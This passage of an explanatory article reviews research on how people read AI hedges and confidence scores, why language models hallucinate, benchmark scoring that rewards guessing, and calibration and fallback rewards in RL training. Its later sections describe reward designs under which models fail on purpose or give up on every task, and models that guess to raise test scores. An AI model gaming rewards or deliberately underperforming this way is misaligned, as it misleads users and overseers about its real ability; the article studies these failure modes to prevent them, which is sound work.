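| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
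| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests each is based on only about 25 judgements, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, a developer can't assume users will interpret a phrase as intended. If a model wrote "I'm pretty sure" before answers that were right 80% of the time, people might rely on only about half of them.

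Numbers look more precise than phrases, but people disagree about what they measure. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, all under 30, and found several interpretations of a confidence percentage. Some changed their interpretation during the interview. Suppose a chatbot gives medical advice that contains ten claims and marks it "85% confident". The number could lead to quite different expectations:

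- A reader who takes 85% as the probability that the answer is right will expect 15 out of 100 such answers to be wrong.
- A reader who takes it as the share of the answer that is accurate will expect one or two of the ten claims to be false.
- A reader who takes it as a measure of how closely the answer follows its source will expect the answer to repeat any mistakes in the source.
- A reader who takes high confidence to mean that the system has already verified the answer will see little reason to check it. One participant described a high-confidence label in this way.

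Even calibrated confidence scores, where answers marked 85% are right 85% of the time, help only readers who know that the number is the probability that the answer is right. Most of the people interviewed preferred percentages to labels like "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact. Some objected that a percentage is vague without an explanation of how the system calculated it.

People also have to guess why a chatbot is expressing doubt. Kim and colleagues asked the 186 participants who had seen hedges why they thought the system used them. More than half thought it had been unable to answer that particular question, perhaps because it had found conflicting information. A few thought the hedge was meant to make the AI seem more human, protect the company from liability or comply with a rule about medical advice. Someone who sees a hedge as a legal formality has little reason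 to trust that answer less than any other.

The first-person hedges may have worked better because of how people interpreted them. About 21% of people who saw them attributed the doubt to the system's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting information or the difficulty of the question. Someone who doubts the system has a reason to check other sources, but someone who thinks nobody can settle the question may see little point in researching it. The experiment did not test this explanation.

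Warren and colleagues recommend telling users what a confidence score measures and how the system produced it. One of their participants suggested highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer. This would at least show readers which claims to check.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Hedges should help more if they appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. One way to arrange this is to use the model's internal probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a probability to each answer letter, and researchers can treat the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. For questions with short written answers, they can ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it assigns to "true".

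In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this internal confidence with users' confidence in the answers. They tested 301 people in the US with answers from three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Participants could not see the model's internal confidence.

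The researchers measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using a statistic called AUC ("area under the curve"). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means that every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The models' internal confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people's estimates. The models' internal confidence therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong that their ordinary explanations did not convey.

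People's estimates were also poorly calibrated. For GPT-3.5, the average gap between people's confidence and the model's accuracy was about 29 percentage points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", or close variants. More confident wording made people much more confident in the answer. Longer explanations also raised people's confidence, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

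The researchers used their existing data to simulate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. Participants had seen all three kinds of wording regardless of the model's confidence, so the researchers kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. For all three models, people's estimates in this subset were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately.

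This is good evidence that people can use such wording, but it does not show how they would respond to a system that always matched its wording to its confidence. The wording in the experiment was not a reliable guide, so participants could not learn to depend on it. They might use it better after experience with a system whose wording was reliable.

When the wording matched the model's confidence, participants made better estimates, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most knew too little about the subject. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases, and when they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. This difficulty does not show up in Kim's experiment, which used yes-or-no questions, because anyone who rejects a wrong "yes" automatically has the right answer. With four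 options, or an open question about treatment, people who recognise a doubtful answer still have to find a better one.

How well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones also limits how much any wording can help. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a well-calibrated model must discard more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Unless training improves that separation, users who follow the model's stated confidence will face much the same trade-off.

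### Explanations, contradictions and sources

People who can't rely on a model's stated confidence can examine its reasons and evidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of them correctly. The researchers varied whether each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the internet.

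Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, much as a warm tone seemed to do in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. An explanation here means the supporting details a chatbot typically gives, such as population figures. These details may be false and may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Some explanations contained contradictions that could alert people to a mistake. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT's help. One of ChatGPT's answers included both the claim that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and the claim that each city had hosted them twice. In the main experiment, people were less likely to agree with a wrong answer if its explanation contained such a contradiction than if the explanation was consistent or absent.

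Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not added them at random, so other features of those three may have contributed to the result. Still, the result suggests that if a developer trained a model to avoid contradictions without making its conclusions more accurate, users would lose one of the few signs of error they can spot without outside knowledge.

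Sources were more useful than explanations. They increased agreement with right answers, although by less than explanations did, and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Theta provided sources equally often for right and wrong answers, so their presence did not indicate whether an answer was right. They probably helped, as the random hedges did, by leading some people to check. The think-aloud sessions support this interpretation. Participants gave a right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT in 11 cases, and in 7 of those they had checked sources. One participant initially accepted a calculation based on the wrong size for a Go board, then found the mistake by reading a source.

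The experiment may overstate the benefit of sources, because links were the only outside information participants were supposed to use. In 4 of the 30 cases in which people checked sources during the think-aloud sessions, they still agreed with a wrong answer. Sources can also be misleading. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation which found that AI search engines often gave inaccurate citations and unsupported statements.

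In a survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI, Warren and colleagues found that reading the AI's sources was among the most common ways to check an answer, while asking about its confidence was among the least common. But people may overstate how often they read the sources. In Kim and colleagues' hedging experiment, participants in the AI groups said they had based their answers on their own reading of the linked sources in about two thirds of cases, but they clicked a link in only about one third.

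Some participants may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it. One of Warren's interviewees thought a link made it seem as though the AI had done research. These readers took a citation itself as a sign of reliability, so a link to an irrelevant or invented page could have had the same effect.

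Warren's participants suggested showing the relevant passage from a source next to the claim it supports. Checking the passage there would take less effort than opening a link and searching the page, and readers would be less likely to assume a claim is supported just because it has a citation. They would still have to judge whether the passage supports the claim and whether the source is reliable.

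## Why do models answer confidently when they do not know?

Readers would need warnings and source links less if chatbots abstained, for example by answering "I don't know", whenever they lacked the answer. Instead, chatbots often hallucinate, meaning they confidently state a plausible falsehood. In their *Nature* paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three were wrong. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". In their 2025 preprint, *Why language models hallucinate*, the researchers asked another model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

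Kalai and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, give two reasons. Pretraining produces a model that fills gaps in its knowledge with likely-sounding text. Developers then judge the model by tests on which guessing scores better than answering "I don't know."

### Why pretraining leads to errors even with perfect data

Models sometimes repeat falsehoods from their training text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if every training text were true. They show that a model that is bad at judging whether a text is valid must also be bad at writing valid text.

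Imagine a finite set of plausible texts, each either valid or an error, and a quiz about them. Half of the quiz items are valid texts, which appear as often as they do in the training data. The other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every text. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the model's verdict counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". Kalai and colleagues prove that

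err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_iiv is the share of quiz items it misclassifies ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is usually small after pretraining.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing an error's share of the quiz with the probability that the model writes it. If the model classifies an error as valid, it writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's 1/(2|E|) share of the quiz.

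The model can also misclassify valid texts by giving them too little probability. Suppose such texts make up 10% of the training data and 5% of the quiz. A well-trained model produces low-probability texts about as often as they occur in the training data, so they make up about 10% of its output. Few of these can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of that 10% must therefore be errors, which is again twice the 5% of the quiz that the model misclassifies.

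The term δ measures the gap between how often the model produces low-probability texts and how often they occur in the training data. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model that produced these texts too often or too rarely could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. Kalai and colleagues call a model with a small δ calibrated, but this concerns how often texts occur rather than the confidence a model states.

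A birthday that never appears in the training data is a good test of the formula. Leaving aside "I don't know", there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error and gets half of the quiz wrong. The formula puts its error rate at 2 × 50% − 1/364 or more, which is about 99.7%, the same as for a random guess.

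### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data. Suppose a naturalist records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list is then about 20%.

The same reasoning applies to birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of birthday questions drawn from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. If it answers these, it will get nearly all of them wrong, so a pretrained model should make errors on at least 20% of birthdays. The birthdays that appear once only help estimate how many are missing, and the model might well remember them.

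In full, the theorem says that with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples and δ at zero, 20% of facts appearing once guarantees an error rate of about 19%. With a million examples, the guarantee falls to about 8%, because Turing's estimate is less certain in a smaller sample. "At least 20%" is therefore a good approximation only for very large collections of facts.

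The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- All the training data is valid. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if it isn't.
- Questions to the model come from the same distribution as the training data, so famous people's birthdays come up more often.
- Each question has one correct answer, written in one way, and nothing else in the data gives a clue to it.
- The model has had no later training that would change how often it abstains.

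The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies mostly on the third assumption. If the data contains no clue to a fact, the correct answer can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training has finished, so no learning method can predict it.

Birthdays fit this description well, but many other facts don't. Country capitals appear repeatedly in the training data, so the theorem gives no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. The theorem gives a minimum for one source of error, so the actual error rate can be much higher.

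It also doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up birthdays in a database and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never invent one. But people seldom write "I don't know" where a birthday belongs, so the program would imitate human text poorly and its δ would be large. Pretraining discourages answering "I don't know", but later training could teach it. Kalai and colleagues therefore need a separate explanation for why hallucinations survive later training, when developers try to remove them.

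### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. So a model can't raise its expected score by abstaining, however unsure it is.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests from four leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

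The researchers also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

For every 100 questions, o4-mini gives about 5 more right answers than GPT-5-mini, so it scores higher on accuracy alone, but it also gives about 56 more wrong answers. Its extra right answers don't seem to reflect greater knowledge. When the researchers told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

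This is convincing evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing. It is less clear whether they are the main reason that finished models guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use test scores to choose training data, model designs and algorithms, so a preference for guessing builds up throughout development. That is plausible, but they don't measure the size of the effect, and human raters who prefer confident answers could also push models towards guessing. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its scores on tests like this one, so developers can resist the pressure to maximise accuracy scores.

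### How a penalty changes the best answer

Some school exams discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention earns 0. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect to earn

p − L × (1 − p).

If the model is 30% sure of its answer and a wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing scores 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8 points on average, so the model should abstain. With no penalty, the same guess would score 0.3 points on average.

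Guessing pays when p − L(1 − p) > 0. Rearranging gives p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if p is above the threshold

t = L/(1 + L).

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. That threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. A tester can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving zero for a wrong answer and partial credit equal to the threshold for "I don't know". For example, 75% credit for abstaining sets the threshold at 75%.

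No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how many people a lift can carry. They propose "open rubrics", in which the tester states the scoring rule in the question. Penalties for errors are an old idea, but researchers have usually applied them only when scoring answers, without telling the model. Stating the penalty lets a tester check whether the model becomes more cautious as the stakes rise, and the model can still guess freely when the scoring rule allows it.

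Some tests instead require models to state their confidence in each answer, then measure whether that confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often they are right. Kalai and colleagues object that this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that got every question wrong and gave each answer 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but a user who ignored the percentages would still believe falsehoods.

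### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four of the strongest models available in late 2025. The method was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice and then checked whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they agreed and abstained if they didn't.

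The researchers first ran the test without stating any scoring rule. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from their published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it.

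The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question. The next table shows average scores, multiplied by 100, under a rule that deducts 1 point for a wrong answer.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the penalty was enough to raise all four scores, and adding the check raised them further. The check also helped at penalties of 3 and 9, and slightly at a penalty of zero. The gain at zero is less impressive because the researchers changed the method there. When its two answers disagreed, the model picked the better one instead of abstaining, so it could no longer lose points by abstaining.

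Instructions also greatly affected one model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of the questions right with no scoring rule, but 46% when the researchers told it to always guess. An accuracy ranking therefore partly reflects how often each model guesses.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check. Answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher, at zero. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence. The scores can't show whether the models overestimated their chances of being right or estimated them well but failed to apply the rule.

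The experiment shows that a different scoring rule can make a cautious method look better. The researchers did not train any model under open rubrics, so they didn't test whether such training would make its ordinary answers more reliable. Users also rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. Someone who asks about a drug dose expects the chatbot to take into account that a wrong answer could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are closer to normal use in this respect.

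### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge from an independent company that compares AI models. Its questions cover business, health, law, software and other fields. It reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions).

The denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it didn't get right, not that half of its answers were wrong. The company also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

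The table combines current figures for Claude Fable 5.2 with results from two Artificial Analysis publications, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 |
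| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 65% to 79% | 59% | about 12% to 21% | about 45 to 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |

The range for GPT-6.2 Astra reflects the fact that Artificial Analysis ranked its accuracy second only to Fable 5.2 but gave no figure.

Fable 5.2 has the best net score despite a high hallucination rate, because it can answer so many questions correctly that it has few occasions to guess. But its lead depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With a 9-point penalty and the same answers, Argon would score about 29, Carbon 16, Fable 5.2 −29 and Opus 5.5 −91. The models might have abstained more if told of such a penalty, and an open rubric would test this.

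The large differences show that frequent guessing is avoidable in current models. Google's models have changed a great deal since late 2025, when the test was new and Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Gemini 3 Pro still had the highest net score, 13 points, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero. OpenAI employed most of the researchers who diagnosed the problem, but its GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest hallucination rate in the table.

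The rates don't show whether Google intended to favor caution and OpenAI knowledge, or how either company trained its models. They also depend on the test's settings and questions. Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a rate of 15%. Artificial Analysis then removed easy questions and rewrote ambiguous ones, and Argon's rate fell to 4%, while the rate for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, hardly changed. A gap of a few points between two models may therefore mean little, but a gap between 4% and 50% is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

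Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions: the 21% that Fable 5.2 did not answer correctly, for example, and the 52% that Argon did not. The questions that a very knowledgeable model misses may be unusually obscure or misleading, so its rate could be high even if it were as cautious as the others. A model can also have a low rate while knowing very little. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and a program that always abstained would have a rate of zero. The formula also doesn't account for tone, so a wrong answer that opens with "I'm not sure, but" counts the same as one that opens with "definitely".

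The rankings that developers compete on have begun to include scores like these, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in its main index and the avoidance of hallucination a weight of 5%. Suppose Carbon guessed on another 10 of every 100 questions and got 5 of them right. Its accuracy would rise from 58% to 63%, adding 0.5 points to its index score. But its hallucination rate would rise from 11% to about 26%, subtracting about 0.75 points, assuming that the index counts avoidance as 100% minus the rate. If it got 7 of the 10 right, its index score would rise slightly. A developer can therefore benefit from this rule only if its model can distinguish guesses that have a 70% chance of being right from those that have a 50% chance.

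## How far can training teach a model to know when it is wrong?

Penalties for wrong answers reduce hallucination with little downside only if a model can distinguish its good guesses from its bad ones. One way to train this ability is to have the model give a confidence level with every answer and to score both.

### A reward for honest confidence

Ordinary RL on questions with known answers gives a model 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, which encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a term for confidence. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

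a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards".

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in a weather journal in 1950, is the squared gap between confidence and outcome. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 for complete confidence in something false. Researchers also average it over many answers to measure how good a model's confidence is overall.

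Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The model earns 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong, so on average it earns

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)².

The confidence q appears only in the last term, which lowers the reward unless q = p. So whatever answer the model gives, its reward is highest when it states the true probability that the answer is right. The reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

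If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model that reports 60% confidence scores 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. A model that reports 100% confidence scores 1 or −1, for an average of 0.20. Under the ordinary reward, both would average 0.60.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires the model to combine facts from two paragraphs that are mixed in with irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The model learned to reason, give an answer, describe what might be wrong with that answer, and then state its confidence as a number.

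They measured calibration by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers sorted by stated confidence, weighted by group size. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer and gets 60% right has a calibration error of 0.30.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error on unfamiliar tasks |
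|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary RL, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After ordinary RL, the model got 63% of HotpotQA questions right and had a calibration error of 0.37. The two figures add up to 1, as they would for a model that always claimed certainty, and this model reported confidence above 90% for nearly all its answers. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

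The unfamiliar tasks were six tests of trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. RLCR cut the calibration error on these by more than half, but the model's confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, too much to be a good guide to its accuracy. The model also sometimes expressed high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question. A single test can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. On CommonsenseQA, every version of the model got roughly 90% of the questions right, so the overconfident model's high confidence happened to match its accuracy.

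Damani and colleagues also asked an ordinary model to reflect on its doubts, but this only reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip its written reflection, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, but it helps some models more than others. With OLMo-2, another 7-billion-parameter model, the error on HotpotQA fell from 0.38 to 0.09, but with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 it only fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

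### Rewards that make failure pay

The 1 point for a right answer is essential. If a developer rewarded calibration alone, a model whose stated confidence matched its probability p of being right would lose p(1 − p) on average. This loss is zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, so any model could avoid it by giving a nonsensical answer with 0% confidence, which is easier than getting every question right. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward for calibration alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

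Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this problem. They let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. For a model to do best by being honest and by trying its hardest, three conditions must hold:

- Greater confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer and never raises the reward for a wrong one.
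- At every confidence level, c × f′(c) + (1 − c) × g′(c) = 0, where f′ and g′ are the rates at which the rewards change. A model whose true chance of being right is c then gains nothing by shading its confidence slightly up or down.
- At zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

RLCR only just meets the last condition, because right and wrong answers both score exactly 0 at zero confidence. If a developer doubles the weight of the Brier term, a right answer at zero confidence scores −1, and a model can benefit from failing on purpose. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being right would then average p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. It would do better to answer "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which scores 0, to every question it is more likely than not to get wrong.

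Tan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, using their own version of HotpotQA with paragraphs missing. The table shows the model's accuracy after training with different rewards. The logarithmic penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the model's confidence in that answer approaches 100%.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
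| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier term (RLCR) | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier term | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier term only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The doubled Brier term did proportionally more damage on harder questions, as the formula predicts. But such an incentive doesn't always lower accuracy. The same reward left accuracy unchanged on one set of mathematics problems and reduced it to almost zero on another. A reward that meets the conditions can still reduce accuracy. With a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, which meets them, the model got 33% of the easier problems in the second mathematics set right, compared with 53% with the correctness-only reward. The conditions describe which behaviour would earn the most reward, but training may not produce it.

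### One reward for every penalty

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the RLCR reward from a different starting point, the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. A threshold t sets the lowest chance of being right at which the model should answer. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and abstaining scores 2t − 1. An answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, so answering scores higher than abstaining only if p is above t.

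Now suppose the threshold could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and a model with confidence q answers whenever t is below q. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns

q + (q − q²) = 2q − q²,

where the first q comes from thresholds at which the model answers and the rest from thresholds at which it abstains. A wrong answer earns −q + (q − q²) = −q². These are exactly the RLCR rewards, since 2q − q² equals 1 − (1 − q)². Training with RLCR therefore amounts to training for all the penalties at once.

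Wu and colleagues first tried the more direct method of giving Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, a different threshold with each training question and penalising its errors accordingly. The model learned to abstain more, but the threshold had little effect on when it abstained, and it refused too often even when told that wrong answers carried no penalty. So stating the penalty during training isn't enough by itself to make a model adjust its caution to the stakes.

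Training the model to state its confidence worked better. The researchers took the ratio of right to wrong answers when the model abstained below a confidence threshold, averaged it over all thresholds, and compared it with the ratio when the model answered everything. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for the small model and 0.207 for GPT-5, or factors of about 2.2 and 1.2 if the logarithms are natural. The small model had trained on mathematics specifically for this goal, so the comparison is better evidence about the training than about the two models' general merits.

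On SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, the small model's calibration error was close to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that is seldom right can be calibrated by giving every answer the same low confidence.

Wu and colleagues also trained a version that rates each step of its solution, so that an interface can highlight the doubtful ones. They had no labels for which steps were right and trained it only on whether the final answer was correct. The improvement was much smaller, at 0.183 on the same logarithmic scale, but Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 0.019.

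### Training a model to give up

A confidence score leaves someone else to decide what to do about a doubtful answer, but an AI agent that edits files or runs commands by itself has to decide when to stop. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents GracefulRL, a method that trains models to make this decision themselves. It distinguishes three outcomes: success, error and fallback. A fallback is any safe alternative to a doubtful attempt, such as answering "I don't know", undoing changes to a database or handing the task to another model.

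The obvious reward is 1 for success, 0 for an error and some value c in between for a fallback. As with partial credit for "I don't know", an attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above c.

In practice, this reward can teach a model to give up on everything. Arora and colleagues showed this with a small network trained to solve mazes. It could try to reach the goal or take an easy path to a safe square, and every maze had a solution. When the safe square was worth 0.3 or more, the network soon went there every time. When it was worth 0.1, the network stopped using it. The network kept doing some of each only at 0.2, which was close to its initial success rate, and even then it soon stopped improving.

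Early in training, a network that solves 20% of its mazes gets more reward on average by taking a safe 0.4 than by trying. But it can't easily recover from this choice. Standard RL algorithms, known as policy gradient methods, learn from the model's own attempts, so an outcome that almost never occurs has almost no influence on the next update. Once the network nearly always takes the safe reward, it gets too little practice at solving mazes to become good at them.

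GracefulRL therefore maximises a different quantity for each task:

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error).

On a logarithmic scale, raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. As successes become rarer, the algorithm gives each one more weight, which offsets their rarity.

The effect is large even in the simplest case, a program with one adjustable score for each outcome. Suppose the program falls back 98% of the time, succeeds 1% of the time and makes an error 1% of the time, with c at 0.4. The gradient that raises the score for success is about 0.006 under the ordinary reward and about 0.59 under the logarithmic objective, roughly a hundred times as large. Arora and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient approaches zero as a model settles on one outcome, and that the gradient of the logarithmic objective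 does not, provided some change to the parameters would still make success more likely. The proofs describe the average update, while real training uses noisy estimates of it.

The logarithm also changes how often it is best for the model to attempt a question. Suppose each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability s, which is below c. The ordinary reward is highest if the model never tries, whereas the logarithmic objective is highest if it tries a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − s) of the time, which is 22% when c is 0.8 and s is 0.1. When s is this low, the attempts give the model practice but mostly produce errors. If none of the sampled attempts at a question succeeds, the algorithm has no success to reinforce, so the model can still learn to stop attempting questions it has almost no chance of getting right.

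### Fewer errors in mathematics and Minesweeper

Arora and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, on mathematics problems. Each problem came with one of five instructions, ranging from always attempting an answer to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing", and the researchers set c to a matching value between 0 and 0.8.

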